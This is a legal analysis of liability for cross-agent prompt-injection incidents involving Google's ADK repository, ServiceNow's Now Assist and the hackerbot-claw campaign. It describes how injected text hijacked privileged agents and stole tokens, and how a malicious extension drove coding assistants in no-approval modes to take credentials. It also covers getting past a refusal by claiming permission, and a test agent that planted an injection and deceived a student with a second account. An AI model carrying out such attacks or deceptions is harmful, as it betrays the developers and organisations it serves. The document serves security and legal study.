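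A confirmation step doesn't work if an attacker can forge the confirmation. The most common successful trick in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's rewritten emails was to invent an earlier message from the user, which the assistant accepted as real. Approval therefore has to reach the payment system in a way that messages to the agent cannot imitate, such as through a button in the buyer's banking software. Limiting an agent's tools can also fail. Lupinacci and colleagues warn that even an agent with one narrow tool could be vulnerable if an attacker can insert extra commands into it.

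The weaknesses of these studies matter less to whether harm was foreseeable than to whether the developer took reasonable care. In *Garcia*, the Colorado taxi case, the company did not have to foresee the exact injury or how it would come about. A single success in 18 attempts is enough to warn developers that a peer agent can pass on a harmful request. To decide how much protection was reasonable, a court would need to know more about how often such failures would likely occur in the product itself and how much harm they would likely cause. The developer is in the best position to find out, by testing its own agent against attackers that adapt.

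If an agent broke a rule in early 2026 merely because it had watched its teammates do so, its developer might have a better excuse for not predicting their influence, since Check Point had not yet published its results. But that excuse would not explain why the agent had access to a folder it was forbidden to open.

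## Google and ServiceNow: agents hijacked inside one organisation's system

Limiting an agent's privileges gives little protection if the agent can get a more powerful agent to act for it. Suppose the buyer in the quotation case uses two agents. One reads quotations and cannot make payments, while the other makes payments but accepts requests only from the buyer's own agents. The seller's text never reaches the paying agent directly, but if it tricks the reading agent into requesting a payment, the paying agent will make the payment because the request comes from one of the buyer's agents.

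Security specialists call the line between two such agents a privilege boundary. Researchers crossed such boundaries in ServiceNow's business software in 2025 and in a replica of Google's code repository in 2026. In both cases, an agent used authority that the attacker lacked, which made it a confused deputy. The cases differ in who set up the agents, and therefore in who could be to blame.

### How an outsider could reach Google's trusted agents

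Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) is a toolkit that many teams use to build agents. Google keeps the Python version in a public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and work on it together. Outsiders can report a problem by opening an issue, or propose a change to the code by opening a pull request. A maintainer has to merge the pull request before the change becomes part of the code.

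*I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026), a report for the security company Pillar Security, describes the AI agents that Google ran in this repository. A triage agent read incoming pull requests and could label and comment on them. It had few powers, but any stranger could give it text to read by opening a pull request. Other agents, running on Google's Gemini models, could review a pull request or carry out other instructions. They started work only when someone with standing in the project, such as a "collaborator", called on them in a comment.

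Google had given the triage agent an ordinary user account, adk-bot, and made it a collaborator, so the automation treated its comments like those of a trusted person. A stranger could not call the Gemini agents directly, but could write a pull request that persuaded the triage agent to call them.

### The test in a replica

Lisichkin tested the attack on a replica of Google's repository with the same automation, using his own accounts in place of adk-bot and the maintainers. The triage agent ignored his early attempts because it was instructed to apply the project's contribution guidelines. It complied when he made the request look like part of that job. The Gemini agent then followed the instructions he had written as an outsider. Nobody had restricted its tools properly, so he could also make it run code and reveal its access token, a digital key to the repository.

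The token let its holder edit other people's comments and submit or dismiss reviews, but not change the code. Lisichkin used it to forge a history for a malicious pull request in the replica. A colleague's comment appeared to approve the change and ask for an automated check, the automated reviewer appeared to have passed the change, and the request for a human review was gone.

Some of the evidence comes from the real repository. Another researcher had already got Google's triage agent to post a harmless marker, which showed that outsiders could inject instructions into it. Google's automated reviewer had also formally approved changes after a collaborator called on it. But nobody has shown the whole chain working there. The Hacker News' *Google Deletes 3 ADK AI Workflows After Malicious GitHub Issue* (2026) notes that the tests are not evidence of a real attack or of a tampered ADK release.

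### The same fault in newer agents

Google soon added two more agents with the same weakness. An analysis agent ran automatically when an outsider opened an issue, and posted its findings as adk-bot. A fix agent wrote code to resolve the issue when an owner, member or collaborator requested it in a comment. An outsider could write an issue that led the analysis agent to post that request. Because adk-bot was still a collaborator, the fix agent would then start work. The Hacker News observes that the system checked which account had posted the command, but not whether an outsider had manipulated that account.

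The attack put more at risk this time because the fix agent's environment held adk-bot's own token, a Google API key and a key to a Google Cloud account. Google had limited the commands the agent could run but not its ability to write files, and Lisichkin found several ways round the restriction. His video shows a single issue leading to the theft of adk-bot's token. The Hacker News asked Pillar what environment it had used for the demonstration, but had received no answer by publication.

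It is also unclear how much harm the stolen keys could have done. Public records do not show whether adk-bot's token could change the main code directly. Google told Pillar that the cloud account belonged to a separate project for managing GitHub and had access to Vertex AI, Google's platform for AI services.

The dates suggest that Google did not ignore a warning. According to Lisichkin, the newer agents appeared over the weekend after his initial discovery. He reported the original weakness on Tuesday 2 June 2026 and the one in the newer agents on Friday 5 June, so that weekend must have come before Google received either report.

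Google did have a related warning: in April it had fixed a flaw that let an attacker use a public issue to take over a triage agent in the repository for Gemini CLI, its coding agent. SecurityWeek's *Gemini CLI Vulnerability Could Have Led to Code Execution, Supply Chain Attack* gives the severity as 10 out of 10 and reports that Pillar found the same template in at least eight other Google repositories. Lisichkin (2026) published the details on 5 May in *My Agentic Trust Issues*.

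The April flaw showed that strangers could take over an agent that reads public issues, which made it hard to justify giving such an agent a collaborator's account a few weeks later. The flaw involved only one agent, so it did not show that one agent could summon another. Under the reasoning in *Garcia*, the Colorado taxi case, a court could still find it similar enough to serve as a warning.

Soon after receiving the reports, Google deleted three workflows, including the analysis and fix workflows, in a change dated 9 June. It wrote that they had processed untrusted content with broad credentials. It also hardened the repository against the attack on the original triage agent. On 2 July Lisichkin noted that adk-bot's token still had broad permissions, although he could not see their exact limits.

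### The human who had to merge the change

Google paid Lisichkin nothing for his first report, though it credited him on its Honorable Mentions page. The reward panel reasoned that the attack "still requires a maintainer to take an action to merge the malicious PR" (pull request), and the panel does not reward attacks that depend on deceiving a person. The panel had not yet decided on his second report when Pillar published in August.

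A reward panel decides which research to pay for, so its decision is weak evidence about legal liability. Google was among the companies that paid for an earlier finding about GitHub agents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. In that case, the agent published its own secret key in a comment without anyone having to approve anything. The panel's distinction is a reasonable way to rank bugs by urgency.

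But the same reasoning could come up in court. Suppose a maintainer merges a malicious change after reading a forged history, and a company that builds its agents with ADK loses money as a result. Google might argue that the maintainer's decision was an intervening act, but that argument looks weak. The maintainer was careless at worst, and under Moore's conditions carelessness never breaks the chain of causation. The maintainer was also acting on false information supplied by Google's own hijacked agent. If the maintainer works for Google, the argument would not shift responsibility away from Google anyway, because employers are generally responsible for their employees' carelessness at work.

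The result could be different if a maintainer recognised the malicious code and merged it anyway, because that would be a deliberate wrong. Even then, a scope-of-risk rule might keep Google liable if its automation was careless precisely because it made bad changes easier to slip in.

Google has a much better argument if it presents the maintainer as part of the design. A human check makes an attack less likely to succeed, which helps Google show a court that it took reasonable care. Lisichkin credits Google's safeguards with preventing the weaknesses from compromising the repository. Google also told him that code had to pass a further internal import and review before it reached the codebase.

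The value of the human check depends on what the maintainer looks at. The stolen token could be used to forge comments, labels and earlier reviews, but not to alter the information a maintainer gets from reading the proposed code line by line. If maintainers caught 90% of malicious changes when reading with fresh eyes, but only 50% when they believed that a colleague and the automated reviewer had already passed the code, the forged history would let five times as many malicious changes through. The check would still be worth having, but Google could not fairly describe it as unaffected by the agents.

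A merge requirement also protects only the code. If an attacker had stolen the keys from the fix agent's environment, the theft would have happened before any maintainer saw a pull request. The same limitation applies to Google's point about its internal review.

For these reasons, it seems best to treat an approving human as part of the design in most cases. The developer decides when to ask a person, what to show them and how often to interrupt them. If the system shows them forged evidence, or so many requests that they stop reading, their approval is a foreseeable result of the developer's choices. The person becomes a separate cause of the harm only if they approve something they had good reason to know was wrong.

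### A boundary that text cannot cross

Google could have placed the boundary better with little loss of usefulness. Willison and Bista's rule would give an agent only the privileges of whoever wrote the text it is reading. This would have limited the triage agent far less than it would a purchasing agent, because a triage agent can comment on a pull request without a collaborator's powers. The agent would have needed another way to apply labels, one that did not let it call on the Gemini agents.

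Restricting what passes between agents would also have helped. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* advises developers never to let untrusted data drive an agent directly, and to extract only specific fields from it. A triage agent built this way might choose a label from a fixed list but could not write a free-form comment that triggered another agent. Pillar recommends separate identities for bots, narrower permissions and a form of authorisation that untrusted text cannot produce, such as a maintainer pressing a button that no agent can access.

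Google later gave similar advice. In *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, Saboo and Dong (2026) tell developers to assume that someone can trick the model and to enforce security outside it. They also recommend that each agent sign database changes with its own cryptographic key. The comment in the ADK attack really came from adk-bot, so signatures would have helped only if the Gemini agents had also refused to follow instructions from the triage agent. Saboo and Dong published their advice on 17 August, after Google had deleted the workflows, so it is better evidence of what a careful developer does now than of what Google knew in June.

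Google's security framework sets a harder requirement, that an agent reliably tell trusted commands from untrusted data. Ye and colleagues' experiments on role confusion suggest that current models can't do this reliably.

The Russian article *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026) reports that the security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin demonstrated similar attacks on systems linked to Google, JPMorgan Chase, the French government's digital service and the US federal government, among others. An agent that encountered a malicious instruction could pass it on as a routine task, and the next agent would carry it out, even though it might have refused the same request from a stranger. A flaw in a tool from the security company Rapid7 scored 2.7 out of 10 for severity, while one in Google's software for connecting agents to databases scored 8.

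Another researcher, Markus Vervier, thinks Mohiuddin has given a new name to ordinary prompt injection. He may be right about the name, but a developer still has to allow for the possibility that an agent inside the company will pass on an outsider's instruction.

### ServiceNow's agents and the restricted ticket

Pillar somewhat overstates the ADK attack in calling it the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a real production system. The full chain ran in a replica, and another security company, AppOmni, had reported a very similar weakness in commercial software in November 2025. That software was Now Assist, the AI part of ServiceNow's platform, which businesses use to run help desks and other internal services. According to SecurityBrief, 8,400 businesses use ServiceNow.

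Agents in Now Assist can find one another and share out a task, even if nobody has put them in the same workflow. If an agent cannot finish a job alone, software in the background looks for a suitable colleague. AppOmni's Aaron Costello found that this depends on three conditions, all of which held by default:

- the language model behind the agents supports the feature;
- the agents belong to the same team, and ServiceNow automatically groups agents that a customer deploys in the same place;
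- the agents are "discoverable", which is how ServiceNow marks them when a customer publishes them.

Costello tested two agents that ServiceNow supplies ready-made. One read help-desk tickets and sorted them into categories, and the other could read, create and update records. Only administrators could use them. He then created a user with very limited rights, who could file tickets but not read other people's. As that user, he wrote an instruction into a ticket.

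When the administrator asked for help with the ticket, the sorting agent read the instruction and recruited the records agent. The records agent opened a ticket that the limited user had no right to see and copied its contents into the user's own ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user administrator rights and to email records out of the company.

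The records agent could do this because Now Assist agents act with the rights of the person who started the task, unless the customer chooses otherwise. The limited user wrote the instruction, but the administrator started the task, so the agents could open whatever the administrator could. This reverses Willison and Bista's rule. An agent with only the ticket writer's rights could still have sorted the ticket, but could not have opened the restricted ticket.

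AppOmni reports that such attacks work only if the agents' tools run without supervision. It does not say whether the records agent ran unsupervised by default or Costello had set it to. If Costello changed the setting, ServiceNow would deserve less blame, because a customer would have had to remove a safeguard before the attack could succeed. AppOmni also had a commercial interest in the finding. On 19 November, the same month as the report, it announced a product for detecting such attacks on ServiceNow's agents (AppOmni, 2025). That is a reason to be careful with its estimates of how many customers are at risk, but not to doubt the test, because ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour.

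### "Works as intended"

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intentional, and updated its documentation. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the new text explains the risks of these settings more clearly. ServiceNow appears to have announced no change to the defaults. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* reports that ServiceNow would not change anything else, but it cites The Hacker News, which did not report such a refusal.

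Costello agreed that the agents had behaved as their settings allowed, and said this made the finding more alarming. He and ServiceNow therefore disagree about responsibility more than about the facts. Calling the behaviour intended also makes one legal defence harder to use. A vendor can sometimes excuse a hidden bug by arguing that reasonable testing would not have found it, but ServiceNow can't easily argue that about a feature it designed. It can still argue that it did not foresee this use of the feature.

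### Who controlled the settings

The table shows who held each role. The roles are the same as in the quotation case, but each column now covers both the manipulated agent and the agent it called on.

| Role | Google's ADK repository | ServiceNow's Now Assist |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied the model | Google | ServiceNow by default, though customers could choose another |
| Built the agents | Google | ServiceNow, for the agents in the test |
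| Put them to work | Google | The customer |
| Chose how far they trusted each other | Google | ServiceNow set the defaults and the customer could change them |
| Likely victims | Companies that use ADK | The customer and the people in its records |

Google can blame only the attacker. The fix agent's trust in the analysis agent doesn't excuse Google, because Google built both agents, gave the analysis agent a collaborator's account and decided what the fix agent would accept. OpenAI was in the same position when its own agents misled one another during the Hugging Face breach. Any excuse Google has concerns its own care. It can say that it responded within days, that nobody had published an attack quite like this one, and that the agents' work had to pass a human review before any release.

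A company in Google's position might still want to know which team made the mistake so it can prevent another. But an outside victim has no reason to care whether the triage agent's developers ever spoke to the developers of the other agents.

ServiceNow has a reasonable case that responsibility lies with its customers. A customer knows which of its records are sensitive and which agents need to work together. Cooperation between agents is also a selling point, and turning it off would disappoint customers who bought the software for it. ServiceNow also gave customers ways to protect themselves. Its *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*, updated in September 2025, describes a supervised mode, in which a person must approve an agent's actions, and a way to narrow the rights that an agent borrows from its user. Customers can also turn off discoverability.

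Some of ServiceNow's defaults were cautious. In new installations, nobody can use an agent until the customer grants access, according to ServiceNow's documentation. Customers of its IT service product must also copy and activate agents and set triggers before the agents will start work on their own, according to ServiceNow's *Important considerations for using Now Assist for IT Service Management*. AppOmni notes that a setting that forces agents to act without supervision is off by default.

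These precautions would not have stopped Costello's attack, however. Controls on who may use an agent do not help when the user is an administrator who is allowed to use it, and ServiceNow warns that these controls do not limit what an agent does once it is running. Preventing agents from starting work unprompted does not help either if the administrator asks them to start.

In the customers' defence, many people never change default settings, often because they assume the vendor has chosen sensible ones. AppOmni found that customers often did not realise ServiceNow had grouped their agents into teams, and that even administrators tended not to know about the software that lets agents recruit each other. A customer who had turned on the protection against prompt injection might well have thought that this solved the problem.

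The amount of work involved supports the same conclusion. Suppose an administrator needs a day to understand the danger and separate the agents into safer teams. If all 8,400 businesses used Now Assist agents (some surely don't), that would take 8,400 days of work, and some administrators would get it wrong. ServiceNow could have shipped agents that couldn't recruit other agents until a customer switched the feature on. Customers who wanted cooperation would then have had to spend time enabling it, so the change would have saved fewer than 8,400 days, but those who never wanted it would have been safe without doing anything.

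A court applying the scope-of-risk rule would be unlikely to treat a customer's failure to change a default as a superseding cause, because the risk that some customers would leave it in place is what would make the default careless. As with the purchasing agent, a contract might still put the loss on the customer, but it would not normally bind an employee whose private ticket an agent had exposed.

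### Whether a warning is enough

ServiceNow responded to AppOmni mainly by improving its documentation. Google also revised its documentation after Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the permissions of agents on Vertex AI. The revised version explains how the platform uses accounts and agents.

A warning shifts responsibility to a customer only if it reaches whoever controls the setting and describes both the actual danger and what to do about it. ServiceNow's pages don't consistently do this. *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* recommends supervised mode for sensitive actions but doesn't mention prompt injection or the possibility that one agent might recruit another. *Managing AI agents in Virtual Agent Designer* describes a "discoverable" agent as one that can respond when it matches what a user says. An administrator could easily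 read that and think only of requests from the company's own staff.

ServiceNow's instructions for publishing an agent, *Select channels and status for an AI agent*, would be a natural place for a warning. ServiceNow revised the page on 23 November 2025, but it still gives the steps for activating an agent without mentioning that other agents may be able to call on it. AppOmni refers to documentation "on-platform", so the new warning may appear inside the software instead. That could work better than a web page if administrators see it before they publish an agent.

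A general caution is much less useful. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents* advises customers to test the AI's output thoroughly and calls human oversight essential, especially in areas such as finance and security. This is good advice, but it concerns results that may be inaccurate or incomplete. A customer could follow it carefully, check every category the sorting agent assigned, and never notice that another agent had copied a restricted ticket.

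Even a clear warning may not be enough if a safer design was available. The American Law Institute's restatement of product liability law puts a reasonable safer design ahead of a warning that leaves much of the danger in place. How far product liability law covers software is unsettled, but the same reasoning applies to negligence. A warning makes most sense where the vendor can't remove the danger without ruining the product, or where customers' needs differ so much that no single default would suit them. ServiceNow could argue that its customers' needs differ this much, but it would have to explain why letting agents recruit one another was the better default. Customers who need that feature would notice if it were off, while those who don't need it probably wouldn't notice that it was on.

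If an administrator has read the warning that a stranger's ticket could trigger the records agent, and still chooses to leave that agent unsupervised to save time, the employer would share the blame for a leak. If the employer had insisted on unsupervised agents against ServiceNow's specific advice, it could deserve most of the blame. The warning doesn't count against the employee whose ticket leaked, because she had no say in how the agent was run.

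In supervised mode, an administrator has to approve each action but may see only a routine-looking request to update a ticket. If ServiceNow's screen showed that the request originated in text from a user with no right to see the record, the administrator would have a fair chance of stopping it, and a careless approval would be largely the customer's fault. If the screen left that out, ServiceNow could hardly blame the administrator for approving the request.

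## Hackerbot-claw: an attacking agent against other people's agents

Security researchers staged the attacks on Google's and ServiceNow's agents, but in late February 2026 somebody used an AI agent to attack real open-source projects. Two of the targets were AI agents run by other organisations. Unlike the Hugging Face breach, where OpenAI was on both sides, these attacks involved separate parties who could each blame someone else.

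### The campaign

A GitHub account named hackerbot-claw appeared on 20 February 2026. Whoever set it up described it as an autonomous security research agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and asked for cryptocurrency donations. The attacks began a week later. *Hackerbot-Claw*, a report for Pillar Security (Cohen, 2026), lists Microsoft, Datadog and Aqua Security among the targets.

Many open-source projects automatically test every change that an outsider proposes. Some ran the outsider's code with the project's own credentials during these tests, and the attacker used this to run commands on their systems. In *hackerbot-claw*, a report for the security company StepSecurity, Sharma (2026) counts seven targeted projects and rates five as compromised. The attacker stole a key from one of the most popular projects on GitHub, and the key allowed changes to that project's code.

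These were ordinary break-ins that did not target an AI. The attacker first targeted another agent on 27 February at Datadog, which used a Claude-based agent to sort problem reports. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper explain in *When an AI agent came knocking* that the attacker filed two reports containing injected instructions, one to put the attacker's label on every open report and the other to add the attacker to the list of people responsible for the code. The agent ignored both and did its normal job.

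### The reviewer that refused twice

The next day the attacker targeted a project called ambient-code, where an AI reviewer running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked proposed changes. The reviewer read a file of project instructions before each review. The attacker proposed a change that replaced the file's contents with a request that the reviewer deface the project's front page, save the unauthorised edit and post a fake approval.

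According to Cohen, the reviewer identified the injection within 82 seconds and posted a warning. Twelve minutes later the attacker tried again with a version disguised as project policy, and the reviewer refused that too. Sharma reports that the second review took 89 seconds and cost $0.39.

The project had made it harder for the reviewer to refuse, because its workflow fetched the outsider's copy of the instruction file and told the reviewer to read it as the master instructions. If the reviewer had obeyed, it would in a sense have been following its deployer's instructions, and Anthropic could fairly have argued that the deployer, not the reviewer, had mistaken an outsider's text for an order.

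Other settings went against Anthropic's guidance. Any GitHub user could start the reviewer, and the workflow had permission to change the project's code. The software printed a security warning about this, but nobody acted on it. The project did restrict the reviewer to reading the change and posting comments. That would have prevented the defacement even if the injection had worked, but not the fake approval, which would have been posted as a comment.

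### Who took over Trivy

Trivy is a free program from Aqua Security that scans other software for security flaws. Cohen and many early reports attribute its takeover to hackerbot-claw, but later evidence makes this doubtful. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* traces an earlier attack to a different account, and Robert's *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot* relays a timeline that Trivy's lead maintainer built from GitHub's logs. The table combines these with Sharma's account.

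| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February, 00:18 | The account MegaGame10418 submits a malicious change to Trivy and probably obtains a powerful key |
| 27 February, 05:12 | Hackerbot-claw's campaign begins |
| 27 February, 12:01 | Somebody starts using the stolen key, and a malicious Trivy extension appears the same day |
| 28 February, 03:17 | Hackerbot-claw submits its own malicious change to Trivy; half an hour later somebody defaces the front page in its name |
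| 28 February, 05:26 | Hackerbot-claw attacks ambient-code's reviewer |
| 1 March, 00:14 | Somebody deletes most of Trivy's past releases |

The extension was published before hackerbot-claw submitted anything to Trivy. The lead maintainer at first thought that the same attacker probably controlled both hackerbot-claw and the account that published the extension. But *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (ramimac, 2026), a site by a researcher at the security company Wiz, labels as false the claim that hackerbot-claw compromised Trivy. It quotes Aqua's post-mortem, which found that hackerbot-claw's behaviour differed from the other events.

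Some evidence points the other way. Proulx (2026), in *20 Days Later*, notes that on 28 February Aqua's hijacked service account created branches with the same unusual emoji name that hackerbot-claw used elsewhere. This suggests that hackerbot-claw's operator could use a Trivy key by then, but not that the operator had published the extension the day before. It is safer to treat the operator and the extension's publisher separately, since they may or may not be the same person.

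### The extension that recruited AI assistants

The code editor extension carried Aqua's name. When a developer opened a project, it tried to secretly start five AI coding assistants (Claude, Codex, Gemini, Copilot and Kiro) in modes that skip their usual permission requests. It then gave them a long text disguised as a compliance investigation, with instructions to collect the developer's passwords and keys and a claim that sending these out was a legal duty. A second version instructed them to publish the results through the developer's GitHub account. Google's security team recorded both versions as malicious, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026).

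An ordinary program delivered this text, so it counts as cross-agent injection only if an AI agent wrote or published it, which nobody has established. The question of responsibility is similar either way, because somebody tried to use the developers' own assistants, with the developers' access, against them.

### What harm is documented

Trivy suffered the clearest damage. Cohen counted 97 deleted releases, while InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* reports 178. Robert found that nearly every method of installing Trivy stopped working, which also broke the security checks of organisations that relied on it.

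Nobody has documented a developer losing credentials through a hijacked assistant. The extension was available for about 34 hours, and Robert found no figures for how many people installed it. Cohen found none of the public GitHub pages that the second version would have created. That is only weak evidence that the attack failed, because the first version contained instructions for assistants to use any channel they could find, including email.

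On 19 March, attackers did more serious harm by putting credential-stealing code into a Trivy release and related tools. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) explains that the attackers could get back in because the company had not replaced all its credentials after the February theft. Proulx found that Aqua had replaced the main stolen key around 28 February, and he leaves open how the attackers returned.

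The March code contained the name TeamPCP. Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026) reports that in August Australian police charged two men whom they allege to be members of that group. The police estimate that the group's whole campaign, of which Trivy was one part, hit more than 1,000 organisations and took over 500,000 credentials. This was conventional malware that needed no AI assistant, so its victims should not be counted as victims of prompt injection.

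### How autonomous the attacker was

Sharma calls hackerbot-claw an autonomous bot. Cohen agrees that software handled the details. Only 11 seconds passed between copying one project and uploading the first change to it, too fast for a person typing. But he concludes that a human operator chose the targets and the strategy, and that a language model carried out the strategy.

Cohen's evidence that a human was involved comes mostly from the account's records. Somebody started 10 of its 69 automated runs by hand, in four sessions at hours that would suit a person in the Americas. Half an hour after the attack on Trivy, somebody also made the account's public updates much less frequent, as a person might do to attract less attention.

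Speed is poor evidence of autonomy, since a prepared script is just as fast. Some of Cohen's evidence that a human was involved is also weaker than it looks, because a model could have reworded the failed injection within twelve minutes without human help. The runs started by hand are more convincing, though they may only show that a person maintained the tool. On balance, Cohen's conclusion seems right, because the claim of autonomy comes largely from the account's own profile, and an operator who wanted to avoid blame had good reason to make that claim.

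The AI Security Institute's tests of July 2026 provide much better evidence of an agent acting on its own than hackerbot-claw does, because the institute ran the agent and kept its records. With hackerbot-claw, investigators could see only what the account left in public. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* describes how the institute's agent, running on Claude Mythos 5, hid an injection in a problem report to manipulate a real developer's Claude Code assistant. The agent also argued with a student who had spotted its malicious code, and created a second account to back itself up.

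### The operator and the doctrine of innocent agency

If Cohen is right, the operator resembles the seller's staff who deliberately planted the instruction in variant (a) of the quotation case. Blomberg's argument about Stringer implies that the operator is fully to blame for whatever he intended and foresaw. The criminal law doctrine of innocent agency leads to a similar result, because it treats a person who uses an unwitting helper as the offender.

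The classic English case is *R v Michael* (1840). A mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, a form of opium, and said it was medicine. The nurse decided the baby didn't need any and left the bottle on a mantelpiece, where her own young child found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The judges upheld the mother's conviction for murder. Neither the nurse nor the child knew what was in the bottle, so their acts did not break the causal link between the mother's act and the death. The mother was guilty even though the poison reached the baby through someone she had not chosen.

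The extension's publisher also did not know which assistant each developer had, and tried five. On the reasoning in *Michael*, that ignorance would be no defence. If the nurse had read the label and refused, as the ambient-code reviewer refused the injected instructions, the mother would have been guilty of attempted murder. The operator's failed injection could likewise be an attempted crime.

The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, a template many US states have drawn on, sets out the doctrine in section 2.06. A person is accountable for another's conduct if, with the state of mind the offence requires, he causes "an innocent or irresponsible person" to engage in it. The Code defines a person as a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or association. An AI agent is none of these, so the section does not literally apply.

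This gap probably matters little. Section 2.06 also covers offences that people commit by their own conduct, and prosecutors have long treated releasing malicious software as the conduct of whoever released it. Federal law doesn't have this gap, because it punishes anyone who wilfully "causes an act to be done" that would be a crime if he did it himself, and it doesn't require that another person carry out the act.

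Innocent agency fits less well as agents make more of their own choices. The mother chose the victim and the poison, and the only thing she didn't expect was how the poison reached the victim. An operator who tells an agent to "find weaknesses in popular projects" leaves it to choose the victim, the method and how much damage to do. The doctrine requires the person acting through the agent to have the guilty state of mind. It can't supply an intention that no human had, so it is of little use in variant (c), where the seller's agent invents the injection by itself.

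If a court one day held a very capable agent responsible for its acts, the agent would no longer be innocent, but its operator would not benefit because he would be an accomplice instead.

### Intent under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. It has separate offences for causing damage intentionally and for causing it recklessly after intentionally breaking in. An operator who picks a target and sends an agent to break into it plainly intends the access.

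Hackerbot-claw's operator could hardly escape liability by saying that he had told the agent to break into projects but had left the choice of projects to it, given the reasoning in *United States v. Morris* (1991). In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer without his choosing each one. It spread much faster than he had planned and crashed machines across the country. He argued that he had not meant to do any damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, as it then stood, required him to intend the access but not the damage.

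The law is much less clear when nobody asked for a break-in. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. If this happened in the United States, the user would have meant to get a place in the class, but probably not to access a computer without permission. The agent's aims would not count, since the Act applies to people. A prosecutor might argue that the user knew the agent would probably break in and deliberately avoided finding out, but ordinary carelessness is not intent. A victim might therefore have a negligence claim even if nobody had committed a crime.

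It is also not obvious that the prompt injection was unauthorised access, because the ambient-code reviewer accepted text from anyone. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not exceed their authorised access merely by misusing information they are allowed to obtain. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's provision on damage fits injection better, because it covers anyone who knowingly transmits "information, code, or command" and so intentionally causes damage without authorisation. The Act also covers attempts, so the reviewer's refusal would not clear the operator.

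According to its profile, Hackerbot-claw was doing research. Since 2022, the US Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research, but the department expects researchers to avoid harming anyone. Trying to get a reviewer to approve bad code in someone else's project does not seem to meet that expectation.

### The maker of the attacking model

Hackerbot-claw's own profile is the evidence that it ran on Claude Opus 4.5. If it did, Anthropic made both the model that attacked ambient-code and the one that protected it. Whether Anthropic shares responsibility for the attack depends on what a careful model maker would have done to stop it.

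Refusing such requests is hard. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* (2026) describes a real intrusion in which Claude stopped after recognising a live system that the operator had no confirmed permission to test. The operator opened a new session and claimed to have permission, and Claude complied. Professional testers truthfully make the same claim every day, and a model that sees only the conversation can't tell true claims from false ones. This is the problem that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof describes. But the model's maker can see more than one session. It could connect the refusal to the identical request that followed, or ask for proof of permission before allowing this kind of work. The model's limited view would therefore be a weaker excuse for a company that never looked for such patterns.

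Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that US courts are unlikely to hold AI makers liable without proof of negligence, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. A victim of hackerbot-claw would then have to show that better safeguards would have prevented the harm. That would be difficult because the weaknesses it exploited had been publicly documented for years, and a competent person with a few scripts could also have exploited them. Anthropic's share of the responsibility therefore looks small, though it would be larger for an attack that only a very capable model could carry out.

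### Aqua Security and its workflow

Aqua had a misconfigured workflow that let outsiders' code run with a powerful key. According to Robert, it had been there since October 2025. Cohen found a comment in the workflow saying that outsiders' code was never executed, so whoever wrote it had considered the danger but misjudged it. Proulx counted at least 33 automated workflows across Aqua's projects that used the key, so this one mistake exposed a lot.

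BoostSecurity's scanner detected the flaw on 29 November 2025, three months before the attack. The scanner is free, so the detection is good evidence that Aqua could have found the flaw itself. BoostSecurity does not say that it told Aqua, so the detection does little to show that Aqua ignored a warning.

Hackerbot-claw also ran code on one of Datadog's systems, but managed only to add a harmless change to a side branch. Datadog had barred automated workflows from changing its main code or approving changes, and had kept important secrets out of reach. Attackers exploited the same kind of mistake at Aqua and Datadog in the same week, but only Datadog had limited the damage such a mistake could do. A court deciding whether Aqua took reasonable care could learn more from this comparison than from any expert's list of good practices.

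Aqua has been fairly frank about this. In *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion*, itaysk apologised on behalf of the project and wrote that it had failed to protect its supply chain adequately or respond as effectively as it should have. The apology does not settle legal liability. Aqua could point out that Trivy is free, that open-source licences usually disclaim responsibility for losses, and that many courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial harm. It probably could not rely much on the attackers' crimes as a defence, because a court that followed *Dittman* would treat a thief's use of a carelessly exposed key as within the risk that made exposing it careless.

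Aqua is also responsible for the extension, which developers trusted because it came from Aqua's account. The case for blaming Aqua is even stronger for March, because by then it knew about the theft and, by its own admission, had left some of the credentials working.

### Assistants that run without asking, and the people who had them

Coding assistants normally ask for permission before they run a command. Their makers also offer modes that skip this step, which are useful for long jobs on an isolated machine. The extension enabled these modes itself, so it exposed even developers who had never turned off the safeguards.

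The makers could have required a person to turn the mode on in a way that another program cannot imitate, like the bank-approval button in the quotation case, but it is not clear that this would have saved anyone. The extension was already running on the developer's computer with the developer's rights, so it could have read many of the same files without an assistant. The assistants therefore might not be a factual cause of the loss in legal terms. However, they could search intelligently for valuable material and send it out through channels that the developer normally used, which makes a theft harder to notice. The makers' responsibility depends on what the assistants added to the harm, which nobody can measure because there is no documented victim.

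Cohen writes that assistants in these modes carry out the task without checking whether a claim of authority is genuine, but he gives no test results. Some assistants may have refused, as the ambient-code reviewer did, which could also explain the lack of known victims.

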